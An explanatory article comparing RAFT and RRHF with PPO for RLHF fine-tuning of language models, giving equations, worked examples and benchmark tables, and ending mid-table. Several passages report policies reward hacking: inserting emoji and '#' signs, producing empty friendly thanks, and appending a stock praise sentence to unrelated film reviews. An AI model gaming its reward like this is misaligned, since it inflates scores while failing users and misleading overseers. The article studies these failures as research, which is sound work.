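# RAFT and RRHF: reward-ranked fine-tuning as a simpler alternative to PPO in RLHF

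## How do RAFT and RRHF work, and what do they remove from PPO?

RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) and RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) are methods for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Dong, Xiong and colleagues proposed RAFT in April 2023, and Yuan, Yuan and colleagues independently proposed RRHF the same month. Both methods replace one step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. That step normally uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm with a reputation for using a lot of memory and being hard to tune. RAFT and RRHF instead collect scored answers and then train the model much as one would on any set of good examples.

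Both groups reported results at least as good as PPO's. RLHF is now a smaller part of the field. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it as one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text, along with fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The last of these is newer, and it raises the same question of how much of PPO is necessary.

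### The three stages of RLHF

The standard RLHF recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability the model assigned to each token in those answers.

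The second stage produces a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and a separate network learned to give each answer a number that fits the rankings. For a pair of answers the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer, r_l the score of the other one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer. Only gaps within a prompt carry information, because adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

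In the third stage, the SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage uses no human labels. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

The weak point of the recipe is that the reward only approximates what people want. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, while the labelers themselves agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That accuracy is good for a model of human preferences, but it still leaves many errors that optimization can exploit. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score should measure. In an early experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model gave high scores to answers with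 emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began inserting both at random.

The usual defence is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. The reward for answer y to prompt x becomes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, and β is 0.1, the deduction is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name.

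Researchers also track perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The RAFT paper reports the trained model's perplexity on human-preferred answers, whereas the RRHF paper uses GPT-2, an older model, to measure the fluency of generated text, so the two papers' numbers can't be compared.

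### What PPO keeps in memory, and why it needs tuning

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, one cycle goes roughly as follows. The policy generates a batch of answers. The reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. A separate value model estimates, at each token, how much reward will follow. The advantage A is the actual reward from that point minus this estimate, so it is positive for tokens that turned out better than predicted. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

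The algorithm takes several passes over the same batch, which saves sampling but invites overlarge steps. So PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the new policy and under the policy that wrote it, and maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

With ε at the common value of 0.2, making a good token more likely stops improving the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

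Run this way, PPO needs at least four models at once, as Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, set out:

- the policy, which training updates;
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, for the KL penalty;
- the reward model, also frozen;
- the value model, which starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alongside the policy.

They put PPO's memory use at more than three times that of SFT, and estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model needs 220 GB with one example per batch. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory footprint at close to four times the size of the policy.

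I would not lean too hard on the number four, someone counting gigabytes might say, and the details bear that out.

The four models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of up to 175 billion parameters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and initialized the value model from that reward model. Models in training also use more memory than frozen ones because they need gradients and optimizer state, which makes the value model a good candidate for removal. GRPO, a later reinforcement learning method, also drops it, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026) this saves close to half the run's memory. Santacroce and colleagues kept PPO but reduced the memory for the 7-billion-parameter run to 68 GB with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the main weights unchanged.

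The other complaint about PPO is that it is hard to tune. Besides a learning rate, it has a clip range, a KL coefficient, a number of passes per batch and settings for the advantage estimate, and these all interact. Dong and colleagues searched over three KL coefficients and two learning rates for their PPO baseline. The scale of the reward also matters, since larger rewards mean larger advantages and a relatively weaker KL penalty. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) traces PPO's instability to swings in the average and range of the reward scores, and reports much better results after normalizing the advantages in each batch.

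### RAFT: train on the best of K

RAFT builds on an older method called best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers, scores them all with the reward model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. This method needs no training, but the model must generate n answers for every query. RAFT does the sampling during training instead, so that the model learns to give its best-of-n answer at the first attempt. Dong and colleagues write K for n, and each round of their algorithm has three steps.

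1. Draw a batch of prompts (2,048 in their language experiments) and let the current model write K answers to each. A temperature setting controls how varied the answers are.
2. Score the answers with the reward model. Keep the highest-scored answer to each prompt and throw away the others.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept, with the same loss as in SFT.

The next round samples from the updated model, and the rounds go on until the reward stops rising.

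Step 2 selects the highest-scoring answer for each prompt separately because the reward model learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Selecting the top scores across the whole batch can favor easy prompts. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, with five prompts and four answers to each, taking the five best scores overall puts two answers to one prompt in the training set and none to another.

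How much can a larger K help? For rewards between 0 and B, Dong and colleagues give the bound

mean reward of best-of-K ≤ mean reward of one sample + B √(log K / 2)

The gain can grow no faster than the square root of log K, where K is the number of samples per prompt. Going from 8 samples to 32 quadruples the number of samples but raises the upper bound on the gain by only 29%. RAFT therefore repeats the procedure with a moderate K.

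A toy case shows what repetition does. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards 1, 2 and 3, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Take K = 4. The winner has reward 1 only if all four samples do, which happens with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. No sample beats reward 2 with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the winner has reward 2 in 0.66 − 0.13 = 0.53 of cases and reward 3 in the remaining 0.34. If fine-tuning reproduced this distribution exactly, two rounds would go like this:

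| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| After one round | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.21 |
| After two rounds | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.81 |

The first round's gain of 0.71 is well below the bound of 1.67, which we get by subtracting 1 from each reward so that B = 2. Two rounds of best-of-4 give exactly the same distribution as a single round of best-of-16, but use eight samples per prompt instead of sixteen. A third round would match best-of-64 with twelve samples per prompt.

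This eventually makes the model's answers less varied. The chance that two answers differ rises from 0.54 to 0.59 after one round, because the probabilities happen to even out, and then falls to 0.30. After a third round, the top answer would have 99.9% of the probability. Real fine-tuning is much less exact, with one winning answer per prompt and a single set of weights for all prompts, but it pushes the model in the same direction, since the ideal policy in Dong and colleagues' derivation always gives the highest-reward answer.

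RAFT can optionally rank the answers by the KL-adjusted reward given earlier, to limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model. This has no effect in the first round, since the two are still identical. After that, it matters only when it changes which answer ranks first. In the toy case after one round, β = 0.1 turns the rewards 1, 2 and 3 into 1.15, 1.94 and 2.88, and the order stays the same. With β = 1 they become 2.53, 1.44 and 1.76, and the worst answer now ranks first because its probability has fallen so far. Unlike plain RAFT, this version depends on reward scale, because doubling every reward can change a ranking by reward minus penalty but not a ranking by reward alone.

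RAFT samples, scores and fine-tunes in separate steps, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. It removes PPO's value model and clipped update. It still needs the reward model, and the reference model if one wants the KL term, but each can stay on disk until it is needed. Because the steps are separate, someone can also inspect each round's training set, which is ordinary text, before the model learns from it, though they may miss some flaws. Dong and colleagues caught the emoji problem when the diversity of the selected answers suddenly dropped, and they cleaned or deleted the offending answers.

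### RRHF: learn the order of the answers

RRHF starts with several answers to each prompt, which can come from any source, including the model itself, a stronger model such as ChatGPT, or a person. In most of their experiments, Yuan and colleagues used six answers per prompt: four sampled from the starting model and two from the dataset, where human labelers had preferred one of the two. A reward model or a human then scores each answer. Sampling and scoring normally happen before training starts.

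During training the model assigns each answer a score of its own, the length-normalized log-probability

p = (1 / |y|) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and the sum runs over them, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Without the division, long answers would score low merely for being long, since every extra token adds another negative number. A p of −1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.30.

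The ranking loss compares these scores with the rewards. For every pair in which answer i has a lower reward than answer j, it adds

max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ)

The ranking loss for a pair of answers is the gap between their two scores if the pair is in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Yuan and colleagues add the ordinary SFT loss (cross-entropy) on the answer with the highest reward, and weight the two losses equally. Multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 gave worse results in preliminary runs.

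Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model currently gives them p values of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. The second answer has the lowest reward but the highest p, so it is out of order with both others. This adds −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3 to the ranking loss for the first answer and −0.9 + 1.5 = 0.6 for the third. The first and third answers are in the right order and add nothing, so the total is 0.9. A training step on this loss lowers the second answer's p and raises the other two, while the cross-entropy term raises the first answer's further. Once the order is right, the ranking loss is zero however small the gaps, because RRHF requires no minimum margin between answers.

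PPO uses a value model to estimate the expected reward, which it needs to tell whether an answer was better than average. RRHF doesn't need a value model because it compares several answers to the same prompt directly. Yuan and colleagues report that RRHF adds only 30 lines to SFT training code.

RRHF's ranking loss removes the value model. RRHF can also drop the KL penalty and its reference model, they argue, because the model doesn't sample during training. With a fixed pool of responses, it can't discover new text that fools the reward model and then produce more of it. When they tried a version that sampled from the current model and refreshed it every 32 training steps, the reward rose sharply and the answers turned into friendly, empty thanks. Adding a KL penalty mostly fixed this, but it brought back the reference model and a coefficient to tune, which they admit was contrary to their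 original intention.

RAFT resamples, and by default it has no KL penalty either. At 64 prompts per step, RRHF's 32 steps use as many prompts as one RAFT round (2,048). The emoji episode is consistent with this account, but the two papers used different reward models and losses, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the problem comes from resampling alone.

### Where the two methods part ways

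| | PPO | RAFT | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models loaded while the policy trains | Policy, reference, value, reward | Policy | Policy |
| Source of answers | Current policy | Current policy, fresh each round | Any source, normally once before training |
| Use of low-reward answers | Negative advantages push them down | None after selection | Ranking loss pushes them down if out of order |
| Use of the reward | Its size | Its order | Its order |

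These are the default settings, but each method can also use the other's. Dong and colleagues also used RAFT to train a smaller model on a larger one's selected answers. Yuan and colleagues also ran RRHF in several rounds, with new samples in each.

Both methods are limited by the answers they train on. RRHF can imitate nothing better than the best answers in its fixed pool, and Yuan and colleagues found that the average reward of their trained models was close to the average of the best rewards in the pool. Better sources raise that limit. For a model they named Wombat, they filled the pool with answers from ChatGPT and three other models. RAFT samples answers from the model being trained, so its limit rises as the model improves, provided that the model sometimes produces a better answer than its usual one. If all K samples are bad, RAFT trains on the least bad of them.

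RAFT also discards most of the answers it generates. With K = 32, it keeps only the highest-reward answer to each prompt and discards the other 31, so a common mistake becomes rarer only because the selected answers gain probability. RRHF gets a direct training signal from the lower-ranked answers too. This takes more memory, since each training step has to process several answers to a prompt where SFT processes one, and Yuan and colleagues list the higher GPU use per prompt among the method's limitations.

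## What did the original papers show against PPO?

Both groups ran their main comparison on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT earned somewhat higher reward scores than PPO, while Yuan and colleagues found that RRHF's scores were about the same as PPO's or slightly higher. Neither group tried more than a small range of PPO settings, so some of the advantage may be due to poorly tuned PPO.

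### RAFT on the HH data

Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on replies that people had preferred. They then trained it further with either PPO or RAFT, using the same 3-billion-parameter reward model for both, and scored the results on 4,608 test prompts.

| | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 |
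| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

RAFT's lead of 0.217 over PPO implies that a person would prefer its reply about 55% of the time. The same calculation against the SFT model gives 82% for RAFT and 79% for PPO, so most of the improvement is common to both methods. These percentages are rough because they come from average scores and because Dong and colleagues found the reward model overconfident when it predicted a high probability.

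Perplexity on human-preferred replies rose under both methods, but slightly less under RAFT. The typical probability of a token in those replies is about 3% higher under the RAFT model than under the PPO model.

Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4 and seven people compare replies from the two models on 100 prompts. The people saw the replies in shuffled order, without knowing which model had written which. Both GPT-4 and the people preferred RAFT's replies more often. This is arguably the most useful result in the paper, because neither GPT-4 nor the people had supplied the reward that the models trained on.

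RAFT took between five and seven hours to train, and PPO took 8.7 hours. RAFT's lower memory use mattered more in practice. Dong and colleagues had also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with the human choice on 81.7% of validation pairs, compared with 75.8% for the smaller reward model. PPO ran out of memory with the larger model on eight 48 GB GPUs. RAFT could have used it on the same machine, but the comparison used the smaller one.

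RAFT improved the images generated by Stable Diffusion about as much as DDPO, a reinforcement learning method designed for diffusion models, while using roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

### How strong was RAFT's PPO baseline?

With a weaker KL penalty than in the run shown in the table, PPO reached a higher reward of about 2.16, though at a worse perplexity. That matches RAFT with 8 samples per prompt (K = 8), which scored 2.143, so RAFT clearly leads in reward only at K = 32. Going from K = 8 to K = 32 took four times as much sampling and increased RAFT's gain over the SFT model by 11%.

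RAFT's better balance between reward and perplexity may depend on the learning rate. In an earlier version of the paper, LLaMA-7B was trained to complete film reviews in a positive tone. RAFT and PPO reached almost the same reward (0.781 and 0.783), and RAFT had the lower perplexity (10.75 against 12). But when RAFT used PPO's larger learning rate, its perplexity became worse than PPO's, and PPO failed to converge at RAFT's smaller rate in more than ten attempts. RAFT's advantage in that experiment was therefore that it could train at the smaller rate. This explanation may not apply to the HH data, where RAFT used a larger learning rate than PPO.

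The two methods also trained different weights. RAFT updated the whole model, whereas PPO trained only LoRA's small added matrices. The evidence is mixed on whether this put PPO at a serious disadvantage. In *trlX*, a paper on a software library for RLHF, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a model needs training to reach the highest reward. On a task that rewards positive sentiment, even the smallest version of LoRA was enough, and freezing about half of a model's layers did no harm. But writing positive text is much easier than giving helpful answers, so LoRA could still have held PPO back on the HH data.

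PPO's learning rate is a bigger worry. Dong and colleagues tried only 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and chose the larger. A still larger rate might have done better, especially with LoRA. When Havrilla and colleagues added LoRA to a different algorithm, they raised the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times Dong and colleagues' highest value. The whole PPO search covered at most twelve combinations of two learning rates, three KL coefficients, and either one or four passes over each batch.

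The scoring is also a problem because the same reward model was used to train and score both policies, so a method could score higher merely through more reward hacking. Dong and colleagues examined this in a separate experiment. They treated their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality, or "gold model", and trained policies on two weaker reward models with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

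Under both RAFT and PPO, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the training reward kept rising or leveled off. With the 124-million-parameter reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak gold score than PPO but then lost a large part of it. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline was much smaller. RAFT therefore still outscored PPO when the gold model did the scoring, provided that training stopped in time. But the gold model was itself a learned approximation, so the test can't detect mistakes it shared with the weaker models.

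### RRHF on the HH data

Yuan and colleagues tried three starting models: LLaMA-7B, Alpaca-7B (a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions), and Alpaca further fine-tuned on the preferred HH replies. They used a different reward model from RAFT's, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Their scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. For RRHF they generated the model's own answers with beam search, which looks for high-probability text, or with a variant that makes the answers more varied.

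| Starting model | Before | PPO | RRHF, beam search | RRHF, diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on HH | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.14 | −1.19 |

RRHF's lead over PPO is largest with LLaMA because PPO learned only from LLaMA's own poor answers, while RRHF also had two answers per prompt from the dataset. Training RRHF on the dataset answers alone brought LLaMA to −1.31, well above PPO's result. Standard RLHF would have used such data for supervised fine-tuning before PPO.

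With Alpaca, the main test case, RRHF and PPO earned almost the same reward after one round. A second round with new samples raised RRHF's reward to −0.96. If we convert scores to preferences as before, RRHF then has a 52% chance of beating PPO on a given prompt.

In 100 comparisons between the one-round RRHF model and PPO, people preferred RRHF 27 times and PPO 25 times, with 48 ties. These votes show no detectable difference, although Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO. RRHF won 52% of the 52 comparisons with a winner, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It would have needed roughly 34 wins to 18 for the difference to stand out from chance. The result doesn't prove that the methods are equal, since a test this small could easily miss a modest advantage for one of them.

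An earlier version of the paper reported 28 wins, 52 ties and 20 losses, a difference that could also be due to chance. It also reported 60 wins and 8 losses for RRHF against the dataset's preferred replies, so the judges could detect a large difference. On pairs that several people judged, any two judges agreed 57.7% of the time and chose opposite winners 15.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, one chose a winner and the other called a tie.

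The PPO baseline was weaker in the RRHF paper than in the RAFT paper. Yuan and colleagues mostly kept the settings supplied with trlX for a different 6-billion-parameter model, and their description suggests that PPO didn't update all of the policy's weights. Havrilla and colleagues, who built trlX, call reinforcement learning "notoriously brittle to hyperparameter choice" and often had to search widely for good settings. They say batch size, learning rate and reward normalization are especially important. Settings that work for one model and reward model may therefore work badly for another pair.

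A smaller experiment in the RRHF paper avoids this problem by using PPO results that another group had published. The task was again to complete film reviews in a positive tone, this time with GPT-2, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Without a KL penalty, RRHF scored 0.861 and PPO 0.796. RRHF's text also had a lower perplexity, 32 against 43. The independent baseline makes this better evidence against PPO than the HH comparison, although the completions were at most 48 tokens long and the reward measured only sentiment.

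RRHF took four to six hours for sampling and another four to six for training on eight 80 GB GPUs, so counting only the training time would leave out about half of the total.

### What RRHF's reward depends on

Yuan and colleagues' results for Alpaca with diverse beam search show how closely the trained model's reward tracks the best answers in its pool:

| Answers in the pool | Average reward | Average of the best per prompt | Reward after training |
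|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four from the model | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| All six, first round | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| All six, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| All six, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first three rows, the trained model's average reward is within 0.07 of the best answers' average. A single answer from the trained model therefore scores, on average, about as high as the best of several earlier ones.

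Better samples still help, but the model falls further behind them in later rounds. Between the first and third rounds, the best answers improve by 0.30 but the model by only 0.08, which leaves a gap of 0.29. Small gaps in the table mean little, because Yuan and colleagues cut test replies off after the first turn of conversation but didn't do the same for the training answers.

The dataset's own answers were a poor source of training data. Training on those pairs alone gave all three starting models a score of −1.31, which was worse than Alpaca's −1.18 before any RRHF training. The model's own samples were better on average, and adding them to the pool accounts for the improvement.

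The ranking loss also contributes to RRHF's reward. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and trained Alpaca only on the best answer from each pool, the reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca started at −1.18, so imitating the best answer produced only 0.04 of the 0.15 gain. That version of RRHF is close to a single round of RAFT with six answers per prompt, which suggests that discarding the lower-ranked answers lowers RAFT's reward. RAFT makes up for at least part of this by running many rounds with new samples.

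Because RRHF trains the model to rank answers, the model's log-probabilities can also serve as reward scores. On held-out pairs of HH replies, the RRHF model gave the human-preferred reply the higher score 61.75% of the time, compared with 46.03% for the PPO model. PPO doesn't directly train the model to rank answers, so the difference is weak evidence of which model writes better ones.

The online version of RRHF, which samples from the current model during training, reached a reward of 0.34 on the HH data, the highest of any version, by producing friendly but empty replies. The dataset's preferred replies averaged −1.24, so the reward scores imply that people would prefer the empty replies about 83% of the time. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86, still above PPO's −1.03 and every offline result, but the human comparisons didn't include the online version.

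On the film-review task, such a failure passed the automatic checks. Online RRHF without a penalty earned a reward of 0.990, largely by adding "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone" to unrelated reviews. Its perplexity was 32.08, the same as that of ordinary RRHF, because the repeated sentence is fluent. When both methods used a KL penalty of 0.1, online RRHF scored 0.635 and PPO scored 0.626.

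## Did the claim hold in later tests with human-preference rewards?

RAFT beat PPO in one independent test, but RRHF lost to PPO in another. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found that RAFT outscored PPO in all three of their comparisons but lost to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method simpler than PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that RRHF scored far below PPO and slightly below a model trained only with SFT. Neither result is conclusive, because Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO models did suspiciously badly and Xu and colleagues don't say which answers they used to train RRHF.

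### REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the basic method for training a policy on rewards. The policy writes an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward R, and training moves the weights in the direction

R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. An answer with twice the reward gets twice the push. In RLHF, R is normally the KL-adjusted reward.

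If all the rewards are positive, REINFORCE makes every answer it samples more likely, good or bad, and comes to favor the good ones only over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, so that below-average answers become less likely. This makes the updates less noisy without changing them on average.

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes k answers, and the baseline for each one is the mean reward of the other k − 1:

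(1/k) Σᵢ [Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ] ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Suppose four answers have rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. The best answer's baseline is 5/3, so its weight is 1.33. The two middle answers get a weight of 0, and the worst gets −1.33. RAFT would train only on the best answer.

With k = 2, RLOO raises the better answer's log-probability and lowers the worse one's, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. RRHF's ranking loss also compares pairs of answers, but it ignores the size of the reward gap and is zero once they are ranked correctly.

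REINFORCE and RLOO treat a whole answer as a single action, so they don't need PPO's value model to estimate an advantage at each token. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards matter less for language models because training starts from a model that is already good. After the first token of an answer, their SFT model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16. Clipping, one of those safeguards, took effect less than 5% of the time in their PPO runs.

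### RAFT against PPO and RLOO

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to answer the HH prompts. They also trained Llama-7B on HH. On 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with the reference summary or the human-preferred reply. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Method | Answers per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
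|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

With four answers per prompt, RAFT beat PPO by 5.6, 12.9 and 31.3 points. But REINFORCE, with only one answer per prompt, also beat PPO, and each of its leads was more than half as large as RAFT's. Almost any other method could therefore have gained much of RAFT's advantage over this version of PPO.

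The length of PPO's replies suggests that something had gone wrong. On HH with Llama, they averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 62.4 for RAFT. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, which used the same model family and dataset, PPO's replies were only 18% shorter than RAFT's. Such short replies have little room to be helpful, and GPT-4 was choosing the more helpful reply.

PPO's low score of 32.0 is probably due to a setting called λ, which controls how much its advantage estimate relies on the value model. At λ = 1 the estimate uses the full reward the answer earned, and at lower values it relies more on the value model's predictions. Vanilla policy gradient, which is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping, beat PPO by 20 points on HH with Llama. Ahmadian and colleagues found separately that removing the clipping made little difference, while the reward rose steadily as they increased λ. Anyone running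 PPO can set λ to 1, so the score looks like that of a badly configured PPO. The learning-rate search was also small, with two values for PPO and three for RAFT and RLOO.

The comparison between RAFT and RLOO is fairer, since both drew the same number of answers. RLOO beat RAFT in all six tests. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points, and only two of RLOO's leads were larger (4.7 points on TL;DR with four answers, and 9.9 points on HH using Pythia and two answers). Results also seem to vary between training runs, because RLOO did worse on HH with Pythia when it had more answers.

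RAFT gained more than RLOO from extra answers. Its average win rate rose from 56.1% with two answers to 59.5% with four, while RLOO's rose from 61.3% to 61.9%. Dong and colleagues used 32 answers in their main experiment, so RAFT might have matched RLOO with a larger sample. But a larger sample would take more computation, and RLOO with two answers matched or beat RAFT with four on two of the three tasks.

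### Does ranking protect RAFT from reward noise?

Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to tolerate errors in the reward better than PPO, because RAFT uses only the order of the rewards. They tested this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one setting, they added it to every reward. In two others, the noise affected the rewards of only about a fifth of the prompts or answers, but it also shifted those rewards up or down. PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward. RAFT, with 32 answers per prompt, did about as well as it had without noise.

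Ahmadian and colleagues found instead that RAFT was more sensitive to reward noise than RLOO. They added noise with σ = 1, 3 and 5, and RAFT's reward fell much more than RLOO's at the two higher levels.

These results are compatible. Suppose that the true rewards of a model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 32 answers is then, on average, 2.07 above the mean. If the rewards used to choose an answer include noise with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer is still 1.46 above the mean on average, so RAFT trains on answers that are much better than average. With four answers, the most that Ahmadian and colleagues used, the best is on average 1.03 above the mean without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 reduces this to 0.33, so RAFT trains on answers that are barely better than average.

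RAFT trains just as hard on an answer that scored highest because of noise as on one that is actually the best. It discards the other answers, so they can't offset a wrong choice. RLOO also makes mistakes on individual prompts, and large noise makes its updates more erratic. But its weights are simple differences between rewards, so independent noise averages out over many prompts and the average update stays correct. Like RAFT, RLOO is unaffected by an error that shifts every reward for a prompt equally, because subtracting the baseline cancels the shift.

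A strong KL penalty caused RAFT similar trouble. On HH with Pythia and two answers per prompt, Ahmadian and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. RAFT then earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the starting model, which the penalty should prevent. At β = 0.1 the two methods moved equally far, but RLOO still earned more. Dong and colleagues had only tested values up to 0.1, where the penalty reduced RAFT's reward somewhat but otherwise behaved as expected.

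The mathematics of the penalty suggests why. The policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Under that policy, every answer to a prompt has the same KL-adjusted reward, so RLOO's weights are all zero and training stops. RAFT still picks one of the tied answers and trains on it with full weight. The KL penalty can change which answer RAFT picks, but it can't make the update smaller.

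### RRHF against a stronger PPO

Xu and colleagues investigated whether PPO's poor results in academic comparisons were due to the algorithm itself. They focused on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, but also included RRHF. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH and scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that they had not used in training. GPT-4 also compared each model's replies to 100 prompts with those of the SFT model.

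| Method | Reward | Wins, ties and losses against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29, 37, 34 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53, 31, 16 |
| DPO on its own samples | 0.678 | 54, 33, 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58, 29, 13 |

RRHF did slightly worse than SFT. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that RRHF improved the model, while PPO clearly improved it.

Three changes helped Xu and colleagues' PPO:

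- Advantage normalization subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates steady.
- A larger batch (512 answers instead of 64) makes each update less dependent on a few unusual samples.
- A slowly updated reference model follows a moving average of the policy's weights, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the policy to its starting point forever.

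These three changes mattered greatly for writing code, where PPO without them did worse than SFT on one benchmark, but they had little effect on HH. PPO's reward on HH was 0.706 without them and 0.718 with all three, and both scores were far above RRHF's. Doubling the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 had a bigger effect, lowering PPO's reward from 0.718 to 0.629. Xu and colleagues also set λ to 1.

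This may not have been a fair test of RRHF, because Xu and colleagues seem to have trained it only on the dataset's pairs. Their appendix lists settings for DPO and PPO but none for RRHF, so the evidence for this is their description of RRHF as a method that doesn't use a reward function. Yuan and colleagues had already found that those pairs alone gave poor results, and their main experiments added four of the model's own answers to each pool. In Xu and colleagues' table, DPO's reward rose from 0.611 to 0.678 when it trained on its own samples, scored by a reward model. RRHF might also have improved with such samples.

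### RRHF as a baseline for SimPO

RRHF did better in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced a new method for learning from pairs of answers. Meng and colleagues tuned RRHF and several other methods on two model families, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The "Base" models had received only SFT on public data before training on pairs from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. The "Instruct" models were the developers' own chat versions. For these, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the model itself and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and worst for training.

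The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The percentages are adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model | Before | RRHF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
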